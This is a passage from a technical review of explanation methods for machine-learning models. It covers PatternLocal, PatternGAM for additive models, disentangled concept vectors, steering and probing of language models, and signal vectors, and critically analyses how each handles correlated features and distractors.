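|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

For whole maps, PatternLocal barely improves on LIME, and the edge filter does better than PatternLocal. Above the threshold, PatternLocal has the smallest distance, but integrated gradients place less importance outside the lesions on average, with very large differences between scans. The researchers argue that people look mainly at the strongest regions, which is reasonable. But PatternLocal comes first in only one of the four columns, so the results on these scans do not support the claim that it consistently outperforms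 other methods. The conference version adds a test on EEG recordings of people imagining movements, where *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports physiologically plausible maps, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

### Additive models

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) lies between a linear model and a neural network. It replaces each product w_i·x_i with a curve f_i(x_i), known as a shape function, and adds up the curves:

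g(ŷ) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Here g is a fixed function, such as the log odds of a predicted probability. Some GAMs also include functions of two features. People consider GAMs easy to interpret because anyone can plot the curves. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, point out that suppressors also produce curves that are not flat, although people take such curves as a sign that the feature is related to the target.

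For example, let x1 = y + ε² and x2 = ε, with y and ε independent. A GAM recovers y exactly if f1(x1) = x1 and f2(x2) = −x2². The curve for x2 is an upside-down U, so a doctor who saw it might conclude that patients with medium values of x2 have the highest outcomes, although x2 is unrelated to the outcome.

Clark and colleagues apply the covariance rule to the curves instead of the raw features:

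a_i = cov[f_i(x_i), g(ŷ)] / var[g(ŷ)].

In the example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets −cov[ε², y] = 0. If every curve is a straight line, f_i(x_i) = w_i·x_i, then each entry is the feature's weight multiplied by its entry in the ordinary pattern, as in PatternAttribution. Curves also allow the rule to detect relations that straight lines would miss. For example, if very low and very high body temperatures both raise the risk of death, a U-shaped curve of temperature covaries with the risk even though temperature may have zero covariance with it.

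The curves can have any scale, which makes the entries a_i hard to interpret. The full method, PatternGAM, therefore fits a logistic regression to each curve separately and reports the rescaled curve b_i·f_i(x_i) + d_i. If the regression's target is the true class, a feature independent of the class gets b_i = 0, even if the original model was badly trained. However, rescaling hides how much the model uses a feature, because an almost flat curve and a curve of the same shape that is a hundred times as steep become identical.

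Clark and colleagues looked for suppressors in a model that predicts death from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. Besides classical suppressors, they found features that predict death on their own but that the full model does not use, and "negative suppressors", somewhat informative features that the model uses in the opposite direction. The two-feature example produces a negative suppressor if y and ε have a correlation of 0.5. Then x2 rises with y, but the model subtracts it, and the entries a_i are 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. Seeing the raw curve beside the corrected one would alert a doctor to the reversal. Clark and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. Neither dataset has a known correct explanation, so these cases don't show whether the method is right. XAI-TRIS does have one, and there PatternGAM improved significantly on popular attribution methods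 and on the usual reading of the curves. The score in that test did not penalize maps for leaving out informative pixels.

PatternGAM replaces the original assumption with the condition that a distractor's contribution through its curve must not covary with the target. This condition can hold when the original assumption fails, but then zero importance doesn't guarantee that a feature is uninformative about the target. In the example with ε², suppose that y and ε are normally distributed and correlated. The feature x2 is then informative about y, but PatternGAM gives it no importance because −x2² still has zero covariance with y and rescaling can't change the curve's shape.

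*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang and Martinelli, 2025) describes several ways in which different sets of curves can represent the same additive model, and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable. For example, if two features always have the same value, adding any curve to one feature's curve and subtracting it from the other's leaves every prediction unchanged. This would change the covariances a_i, so PatternGAM could give different answers for models that make the same predictions.

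### Forcing concept directions apart

Pattern-CAVs contain a share of every concept that tends to occur together with the intended one. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, the CAVs for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, attribute such similarities to correlations in the data and push the directions apart. They train all the CAVs jointly with the loss

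L = L_CAV + α·‖C·Cᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the CAVs, so C·Cᵀ contains their cosine similarities if they have length 1. L_CAV is the squared error of the ordinary pattern-CAVs. The other term is a penalty, weighted by α, that is zero when all CAVs are perpendicular. Another setting can increase the penalty for selected pairs of concepts.

In tests with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular within 300 rounds of training. Erogullari and colleagues used AUROC as a stand-in for the accuracy of the directions, measuring how well each CAV separates images with and without its concept. For VGG-16 on CelebA, they varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values between about 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave perpendicular CAVs with no loss of average AUROC, and often a small gain, while larger values reduced it drastically. Results differed between concepts, with "pale skin" gaining the most and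 "young" losing the most.

AUROC is a poor stand-in here because it measures how well a direction separates samples, which is what a filter is for. In the two-feature example, if y and ε are two independent concepts, their true directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the covariance rule finds both exactly. These directions are 45 degrees apart. Turning each one 22.5 degrees away from the other would make them perpendicular. It would also move the direction for y towards the filter (1, −1) and raise its correlation with y from 0.71 to 0.86. Both measures used in the study would improve, although both directions would now be wrong.

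The method assumes that the network represents the concepts in perpendicular directions. Erogullari and colleagues note that a layer with many more neurons than concepts has room for this, but training doesn't necessarily produce such directions. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so the representations of these two concepts may overlap because the concepts are physically related.

Even if the assumption holds, the penalty does not determine which direction should turn. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two concepts have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance rule returns (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Turning both by the same angle until they are perpendicular recovers the true directions. But if the second concept is three times as strong, the estimates are (1, 1.5) and (0.5, 3). Equal turns reduce the error for the weaker concept from 56 to 23 degrees but increase the error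 for the stronger one from 9 to 23 degrees.

The tests that use the directions are more convincing than the AUROC scores. Erogullari and colleagues added the CAV for "wearing necktie" to the internal code of an image generator. Their results are example faces rather than measurements. The ordinary pattern-CAV added moustaches and glasses as well as a necktie, while the perpendicular one added mainly the necktie.

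In a controlled test, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a network trained to recognise blond hair would learn to use the timestamp. They also added a white box to half the stamped photographs and a tenth of the unstamped ones. Then they subtracted the timestamp's direction from the network's activations. With the ordinary pattern-CAV, accuracy rose slightly on photographs with a timestamp but fell considerably on clean ones. The perpendicular CAV gave good accuracy on both.

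The loss has the same cause as in the melanoma timestamp example. Blond people appear far more often in stamped photographs than in unstamped ones, so the pattern-CAV for the timestamp also contains a large share of the direction for blond hair, which the network needs. Making the timestamp CAV perpendicular to the one for blond hair prevents this, even if neither direction is exactly right.

### Detecting and steering in language models

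Adding a necktie by changing activations is an example of *steering*. Researchers similarly steer language models by adding a vector to the activations while the model writes, so that the text expresses a concept. They can also detect a concept by checking whether the dot product of the activations and a vector is high. The difference of class means and the weights of a linear classifier are both candidates for that vector.

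In the two-feature example, let x1 and x2 be two activations, y the concept and ε something else in the text. For a concept that varies in degree, the covariance rule replaces the difference of class means. The table shows how well each direction detects y and what else changes when one adds enough of the vector to raise y by one unit.

| Direction | Correlation between y and ε | Correlation of the reading with y | Change in ε when steering |
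|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0, 0.5 or −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Class means | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Class means | 0.5 | 0.82 | +0.5 |
| Class means | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Classifier weights are always best for detection, but steering with them also lowers ε. Steering with the class means leaves ε unchanged only if ε is independent of the concept. Otherwise, it changes ε by as much as ε usually changes with y. That change may not matter to a user who wants typical texts about the concept, but it will matter to one who wants to add only the concept.

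The way researchers produce the example texts can therefore affect the direction they find. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, includes a prompt that asks for an ordinary answer to an instruction and another that asks for an answer related to a given concept, even if its overall meaning is not fully coherent. If researchers computed class means from these two kinds of answer, the difference could contain a direction for incoherence as well as the concept, and steering with it could make the text worse for a reason unrelated to the concept.

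*AxBench* reports that simple baselines steer better than *sparse autoencoders*, which learn a large set of directions without labels and describe each activation with only a few of them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They chose and labelled the autoencoders' directions with a supervised procedure, and steering then worked almost as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. The original ranking thus depended partly on how one picks a direction from the set. Steering scores are also based on the generated text, not on the angle between a vector and the concept's true direction, so a vector can score well because it also changes something that tends to accompany the concept.

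### Predicting representations from several features

When labels for the accompanying concepts exist, one can separate the directions without assuming they are perpendicular. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does this for models of text and speech. It uses an *encoding probe*, which predicts a model's activations from many properties at once, whereas the usual *decoding probe* predicts a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from the activations.

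Suppose the activations are

x = a1·c1 + a2·c2 + a3·u + n,

where the researcher has measured the concepts c1 and c2 but not u, and the noise n does not covary with any of them. A multiple regression of x on c1 and c2 first removes from c1 everything that c2 can linearly predict. Call the remainder r1. The coefficient of c1 is then cov[x, r1]/var[r1], which is the covariance rule with r1 in place of the target. The remainder has zero covariance with c2 by construction, so a2 drops out and the coefficient is

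a1 + a3·cov[u, r1]/var[r1].

In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.5, the covariance rule gave (1.5, 0.5) for y. If ε is measured, subtracting the part of y that it linearly predicts leaves y − 0.5·ε, which has variance 0.75. This remainder has covariance 0.75 with x1 and 0 with x2, so regressing each feature on it gives (1, 0), the true pattern.

The unmeasured concept u stays in the formula. The assumption is now that whatever is missing from the regression does not covary with the part of each concept that the other measured concepts leave unexplained. Adding measured concepts can increase the error from u. Suppose c1 has a correlation of 0.1 with u and 0.8 with c2, c2 is uncorrelated with u, and all three have variance 1. Without c2 in the regression, the error from u in the coefficient of c1 is 0.1 times a3. Adding c2 removes the error from c2 but raises the error from u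 to 0.1/0.36, or 0.28, times a3, because the remainder r1 has only 36% of the variance of c1 but the same covariance with u.

Shen and colleagues use the regression to measure contributions instead of directions. They remove one group of features, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained variance in the activations increases. This puts different properties on a common scale, which decoding cannot do. In the speech model wav2vec2, decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3% (averaged over classes, each at its best layer), but the speaker does not necessarily influence the activations more, because a property that changes them only slightly can still be easy to decode.

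They applied the method to three versions of wav2vec2 and to BERT, a text model, using about 230,000 samples of speech and 180,000 of text. The features described acoustics, speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar and vocabulary. The speaker's influence varied strongly with the dataset and what the model had been trained to do. Grammar and vocabulary each contributed something the other did not explain.

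Removing one group measures only its unique contribution. If c1 and c2 have a correlation of 0.9, removing c1 loses only 19% of the variance that c1 contributes, since c2 accounts for the rest. Shen and colleagues suggest also removing both together, which reveals the shared part. They used ridge regression, whose penalty can mix correlated features again, because a larger penalty turns the coefficients back towards each feature's separate covariance with the activations. With this many samples and a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the effect is probably small.

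Imperfect measurement is a more serious problem, because a regression can only remove what the researcher has measured. In the two-feature example, if the measurement error is as large as ε itself, the estimate is about (1.29, 0.29), so more than half of the original error remains. Shen and colleagues represent vocabulary with fastText vectors, a fixed list of numbers for each word, and describe them as a proxy. A word's grammatical category may partly make up for what its vector misses, so some of grammar's separate contribution could still come from vocabulary.

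Speaker identity has a similar weakness. If each speaker in the recordings used a different microphone, the speaker label would also identify the microphone, and the method would attribute the microphone's effect on the activations to the speaker unless the acoustic features captured it. Shen and colleagues say that their method is observational and cannot establish causes or show what role a feature plays in the model's computations. They cite earlier evidence that wav2vec2 represents speaker identity in directions perpendicular to those for speech sounds, which gives some support to the assumption behind the orthogonality penalty, at least for that pair of properties.

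## Signal vectors and their comparison with the covariance rule, 2025 and 2026

Regressing activations on several concepts at once works only for concepts that someone has measured. Some correlations arise because one concept rules out another. If a small patch of a photograph shows a car, it usually doesn't show a tree, so the two concepts are negatively correlated. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, remove this kind of correlation by estimating a concept's direction only from patches that contain the concept. They call the result a *signal vector*. Their method also finds the concepts without labels. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2026.

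### A filter and a signal vector for each concept

The method works on a convolutional layer of an image classifier. Each location in the layer's output describes one patch of the image, and x is the list of activations at that location. The assumed model is

x = α₁·s₁ + α₂·s₂ + … + β₁·d₁ + β₂·d₂ + … + c,

where s_i is the encoding direction of concept i and α_i is its signal value. The d's are distractor directions, the β's are the amounts of each distractor, and c is a constant. Kindermans and colleagues had used the same model with a single signal. A concept counts as present when its signal value exceeds a threshold, so a patch without a car still has a signal value for "car", but a low one.

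Each concept also has a filter w_i and a threshold b_i, which together form a *concept detector*. The detector is positive when w_i·x > b_i. To extract α_i, apart from a constant, the filter must satisfy w_i·s_i = 1 and be perpendicular to all distractors and all other concepts' encoding directions.

The signal vector is the covariance rule applied to the filter's output on positive patches only:

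ŝ_i = cov₊[x, w_i·x] / var₊[w_i·x].

PatternNet's a₊, in the form that Sixt and colleagues gave, is a precedent with a threshold of zero.

### The error from mutually exclusive concepts

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the estimator on synthetic data in which each patch contains exactly one of three equally common concepts. A concept's signal value is uniformly distributed between 2.75 and 5 when the concept is present and between 0 and 2.25 when it is absent. They show the ordinary covariance rule's error only in a chart, but these settings are enough to derive its size.

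The average signal value is 3.875 for a present concept, 1.125 for an absent one and 2.04 overall. A present concept is therefore 1.83 above its mean, and an absent one is 0.92 below. In a third of the patches concept i is present and concept j is absent, in another third it is the reverse, and in the rest both are absent. This gives

cov[α_i, α_j] = (−1.83·0.92 − 0.92·1.83 + 0.92²)/3 = −0.84.

The variance of α_i has two parts. The difference between present and absent contributes (1.83² + 2·0.92²)/3 = 1.68, and the spread within each range contributes 2.25²/12 = 0.42, for a total of 2.10. As with any correlated distractor, the covariance rule adds a share of the other directions equal to the slope, here −0.84/2.10 = −0.40:

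cov[x, α_i]/var[α_i] = s_i − 0.40·(s_j + s_k).

If the three directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between this estimate and s_i is 1/√(1 + 2·0.40²) = 0.87. In the synthetic data, the directions have pairwise cosines of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.21 instead of 0, which reduces the similarity to between 0.78 and 0.79.

Among only the patches that contain concept i, its signal value α_i still varies between 2.75 and 5. The signal values of the other two concepts vary between 0 and 2.25, but are now independent of α_i. Their covariances with α_i are therefore zero, so the covariance rule returns s_i.

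A pattern-CAV, the difference of the class means, does worse than the covariance rule on these data. When concept i is present, α_j averages 1.125. When concept i is absent, concept j is present half the time and α_j averages 2.5. The difference of −1.375 is half the size of the 2.75 difference in α_i, so each of the other concepts has a share of −0.50. The table assumes that the true signal values and labels are known.

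| Method | Patches | Estimate, apart from length | Error if directions were perpendicular | Error for the directions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-CAV | all | s_i − 0.50·(s_j + s_k) | 35° | 48° |
| Covariance rule | all | s_i − 0.40·(s_j + s_k) | 29° | 38–39° |
| Signal vector | positive only | s_i | 0° | 0° |

These are errors only under the generative definition of signal. Under the statistical one, the pattern-CAV is correct.

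When concepts are this mutually exclusive, the average activations for each label aren't enough to determine what a concept adds by itself. These averages stay the same if we add the same vector to all three encoding directions and adjust the constant c. The missing information has to come from differences among patches that all contain the concept.

### Learning the directions together

Because the method has no labels, it learns its filters by clustering patches with similar activations. Some losses encourage each detector to be clearly positive or negative for a patch and to separate the two groups of patches by a wide margin. Others encourage only a few detectors to be positive for any patch, or prevent clusters from becoming too small or too large.

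Another loss moves the activations to a point where every detector is exactly at its threshold, and favors filters for which the network's prediction at that point is as uncertain as possible. The reasoning is that the prediction should be uncertain when the evidence about every concept is ambiguous. In one version, the activations may move only along the signal vectors. Doumanoglou and colleagues set target values for most of these losses instead of weighting them all by hand.

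Of the losses, the orthogonality loss matters most for the encoding directions. It pushes each filter w_i to be perpendicular to the other concepts' signal vectors ŝ_j, and is approximately the root mean square of the cosines between w_i and ŝ_j over all pairs with i ≠ j. Unlike the penalty of Erogullari and colleagues, it doesn't turn correct concept directions away from each other. If y and ε in the two-feature example are two concepts, the filters (1, −1) and (0, 1) are each perpendicular to the other concept's direction, so the loss is zero at the correct solution.

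The directions can still be wrong when the loss is zero. Suppose the two concepts are x1 and x2, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) mix them equally, and each filter's signal vector points in the same direction as the filter. Each filter is then perpendicular to the other's signal vector, so the loss is zero, but both filters and both signal vectors are 45 degrees off. Only the clustering and the network's predictions can rule out such a solution.

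The number of concepts also limits what the filters can do. In ResNet18, the layer studied has 512 activations, and in some experiments the method learned 512 concepts. If the signal vectors are linearly independent, a filter that is perpendicular to 511 of them has a fixed direction and can't be adjusted to cancel a distractor. With more concepts than activations, the filters generally could not be exactly perpendicular to all the other concepts' signal vectors, so they could extract the signal values only approximately. Doumanoglou and colleagues use at most as many concepts as activations in their experiments but say that the method is not technically limited to this case.

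### Results on the synthetic data

The synthetic patches have eight activations, three concepts and two distractors, whose amounts vary independently between 0 and 5. Each image has two patches, and the pair of concepts in them determines its class. A small network learned to classify the images with 96% accuracy.

Given the true signal values, signal vectors matched the encoding directions almost perfectly. This was certain in advance because the data satisfy the estimator's assumptions exactly. The covariance rule on all patches was less accurate, as the derivation predicts. In the harder test, everything was learned without labels or signal values. The detectors still classified every patch correctly, and the signal vectors again matched the true directions almost perfectly. The typical error in the extracted signal values was 0.06.

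Without the orthogonality loss, the detectors still classified every patch correctly, but the error in the signal values rose to 0.31 and the signal vectors became less accurate. For comparison, the signal value of a present concept has a standard deviation of only 0.65.

A likely reason is that subtracting the other concepts helps a detector, since the presence of one concept is evidence against the others. For example, if a filter subtracts 0.2 of each of the other two signal values, the average difference between positive and negative patches grows from 2.75 to 3.3. The signal values then have an error of 0.32, close to the reported 0.31. The signal vector becomes s_i − 0.2·(s_j + s_k), which is 16 degrees from s_i if the directions are perpendicular.

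On real networks, the orthogonality loss in most cases made the detectors agree less well with human labels. For the image classifier Inception-v3 with 2,048 concepts, for example, adding the loss reduced the share of labelled patches that the detectors found from 0.30 to 0.16, while the share of detections that were correct barely changed.

The synthetic data are also unusually easy because there is a gap of 0.5 between the highest signal value of an absent concept and the lowest of a present one. Real concepts don't generally have such a gap. Each distractor varies over a range of 5, so a filter that picks up more than a tenth of one would close the gap and misclassify some patches. Training the filters to classify patches therefore also trains them to remove most of each distractor's effect. Doumanoglou and colleagues found that the learned filters were perpendicular to both distractors,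 although no loss explicitly required this.

### Changing an image to follow a concept

The true encoding directions of a real network are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues devised a test based on *activation maximisation*, which changes an image's pixels step by step to increase a chosen quantity inside the network. They started from images in which a detector had found its concept and increased the filter's output at the places where the concept was found. They then fitted a straight line to the changing activations at those places and called its direction the *dreaming direction*, after the Deep Dream program they used. A correct signal vector should point in the same direction.

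The test covered 100 randomly chosen concepts in each network, with ten images per concept and 40 steps per image, and included only detectors that agreed at least slightly with a human label. In both ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the cosine similarities between signal vectors and dreaming directions were above 0.7. Signal vectors computed from all patches, instead of only the positive ones, matched the dreaming directions clearly less well. The orthogonality loss had little effect on the 90% figure, probably because the filters were nearly perpendicular to the other signal vectors even without it.

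The two-feature example shows why this test is informative. Suppose that changing an image can change only y and ε. Small steps that raise the output of the filter w then change y in proportion to w·a_s and ε in proportion to w·a_d. For w = (1, −1) these products are 1 and 0, so the activations move along (1, 0), the true pattern. Changing the activations directly instead of the image would move them along the filter. The test can also detect the covariance rule's error for correlated concepts, because the optimiser can change y without changing ε even if they usually vary together.

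But the test can't detect a filter that fails to cancel a distractor. The ridge filter (0.4, −0.2) from the earlier example has w·a_s = 0.4 and w·a_d = 0.2, so the activations move along

0.4·(1, 0) + 0.2·(1, 1) = (0.6, 0.2).

The covariance rule gives this filter the pattern (3, 1), which has the same direction. Their cosine similarity is therefore 1, although both directions are 18 degrees off. The test uses the learned filter to choose the images and to change them, so agreement shows that the two members of a pair are consistent with each other, but not that either represents the intended concept.

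The threshold of 0.7 is also lenient, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. At a correlation of −0.5 in the two-feature example, the covariance rule's wrong pattern (0.5, −0.5) has a similarity of 0.71 with the true one and would pass. In a layer with 512 activations, random directions would score close to zero, so the results are far better than chance. But comparing each signal vector with the dreaming directions of other concepts, or running the same test on pattern-CAVs, would be more informative. The abstract of the 2025 preprint of *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* cites the test as evidence that signal vectors are faithful estimators of the encoding directions. The abstract of the 2026 version does not include this claim.

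The improvement from using only positive patches needs a different explanation here than in the synthetic data. With 448 concepts in ResNet18, the average detector is positive on about 0.3% of patches. If the signal values were distributed as in the synthetic data but each concept were this rare, exclusivity would give each of the other concepts a share of only about −0.00015, instead of −0.40. A more likely cause is that about 99.7% of patches lack the concept, so the ordinary covariance rule mostly describes what changes the filter's output when the concept is absent, which may have little to do with the concept.

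### Influence compared with pattern-CAVs

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared signal vectors with pattern-CAVs in ResNet18 by measuring how much each direction influences the network's predictions. They used human labels to name the learned detectors and computed a pattern-CAV for each name. Then they moved the activations a fixed distance along each direction and recorded how consistently each class's score rose or fell.

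Their summary score is the share of concept-class combinations in which the pattern-CAV has significantly more influence than the signal vectors with the same name. They take a score above 0.5 to favour pattern-CAVs. The score was 0.34, so they conclude that signal vectors are more influential.

This score puts pattern-CAVs at a disadvantage because several detectors can have the same name, and under the significance rule a pattern-CAV wins only if its influence exceeds that of every signal vector with that name. If all the directions were equally good, a pattern-CAV would win half the time against one signal vector but only a quarter of the time against three. The 407 detectors that agreed sufficiently with a label had 269 different names, or about 1.5 detectors per name. Equal influence would therefore give a score between 0.40 and 0.50, or lower if there are ties, which count against the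 pattern-CAV. A score of 0.34 suggests at most a small advantage for signal vectors.

The directions also represent slightly different concepts. The learned detectors found only about 20% of the patches containing the concept in their name, while detectors trained on labels found 60%. So a signal vector named "building" may represent only one kind of building, while the pattern-CAV represents all kinds.

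More importantly, a direction with more influence isn't necessarily closer to the true one. The earlier linear head with weights (1, −1) ignores a concept along (1, 1), so the correct direction has no influence on the output, and any error that tilts it towards one of the two activations increases its influence. In the ResNet18 results, the most influential directions came from *principal component analysis*, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. But its detectors were right only 25% of the time, compared with 81% for those learned with signal vectors. Doumanoglou and colleagues observe that influence tends to fall as directions become easier to interpret.

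Training also gave the signal vectors an advantage over the pattern-CAVs, because one of the losses adjusts the signal vectors to the network's predictions, and the pattern-CAVs were not optimised in this way. In EfficientNet, adding this loss and the orthogonality loss raised the number of signal vectors with a significant effect on at least one class from 93 to 673 out of 1,120.

### A watermark on chess pieces

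In a smaller experiment comparing the directions themselves, Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a network to distinguish bishops, knights and rooks, and printed the word "rook" on half of the rook images. The network learned to classify any piece with this watermark as a rook. Its accuracy was 0.93 on clean images and 0.34 on watermarked ones.

The method learned six detectors, one of which responded to the watermark. Its signal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the pattern-CAV computed from the known positions of the watermark. So for a single conspicuous artefact, the two methods give nearly the same direction, and the signal vector needs no labels. But this comparison can't show which method is better when they disagree.

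The researchers then corrected the network without retraining it. Whenever the detector found a watermark, they subtracted enough of the signal vector to bring the filter's output down to its average for patches without the watermark. Accuracy on watermarked images rose from 0.34 to 0.65, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.01. Subtracting along the filter instead brought no improvement, nor did subtracting along nine out of ten random directions.

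The two-feature example shows why subtracting the filter fails to remove the signal. Subtracting y/2 times the filter w = (1, −1) from (y + ε, ε) leaves (y/2 + ε, y/2 + ε). The filter's output is now zero, but half the signal remains in x1, and the same amount has been added to x2. Any later layer that combines the activations differently can still use it. Subtracting y times the pattern (1, 0) leaves (ε, ε), which contains no signal.

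### Remaining sources of error

Signal vectors rely on concepts varying independently among the patches that contain the concept of interest. Selecting positive patches removes correlations between the presence of one concept and the absence of another, but not correlations that remain within the positive group. In the two-feature example with normally distributed values and a correlation of 0.5, ε rises by half a unit on average for every unit of y, whether y is high or low. Keeping only samples with y > 1 therefore leaves the estimate at (1.5, 0.5). Smiling and high cheekbones are probably related in this way.

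Exclusivity can still occur among positive patches. Suppose a patch shows part of a car and part of a road, and each signal value is the share of the patch that the concept fills. A larger share of car leaves less room for road, so the signal vector for "car" is s_car − s_road.

Using only positive patches also makes distractors more harmful. Suppose a filter's output changes by l for each unit change in a distractor. The signal vector then includes the distractor's direction with a weight of l times the distractor's variance, divided by the variance of the signal value. In the synthetic data, the distractor's variance is 2.08, and using only positive patches reduces the signal value's variance from 2.10 to 0.42. The distractor's weight therefore rises from about l to about 5l.

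With perpendicular directions and l = 0.1, the signal vector is 26 degrees off, compared with 30 degrees for the ordinary covariance rule. Above about l = 0.12, the ordinary rule is more accurate. In the synthetic data, a filter can't pick up this much of a distractor without misclassifying patches, but this may not hold in a real network.

The restriction also increases random errors. In the synthetic data, it reduces the number of patches from 6,000 to 2,000 and the standard deviation of the signal value from 1.45 to 0.65, so random errors in the estimate become almost four times as large for the same amount of unrelated variation. The errors are larger for rare concepts, which have fewer patches. For ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at 400 patches. In a cluster of that size, if the unrelated variance summed over all activations were 100 times the variance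 of the signal value, random error alone would turn the signal vector by about 27 degrees.

Finally, the method needs signal values that vary by degree. With only 0/1 labels, every positive patch has the label 1, so the covariance and variance are both zero and the formula is undefined. Labels are enough to compute a pattern-CAV directly, but computing a signal vector requires first training a filter and using its output, which may contain distractors.

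Even with such a filter, the method has little information to use when a concept hardly varies among the positive patches. The watermark was the same word in every image, yet its signal vector agreed with the pattern-CAV. This may be partly because the detector's positive patches overlapped with the true ones by only 85%. Some of them may have lacked the watermark, which would have supplied the missing variation.
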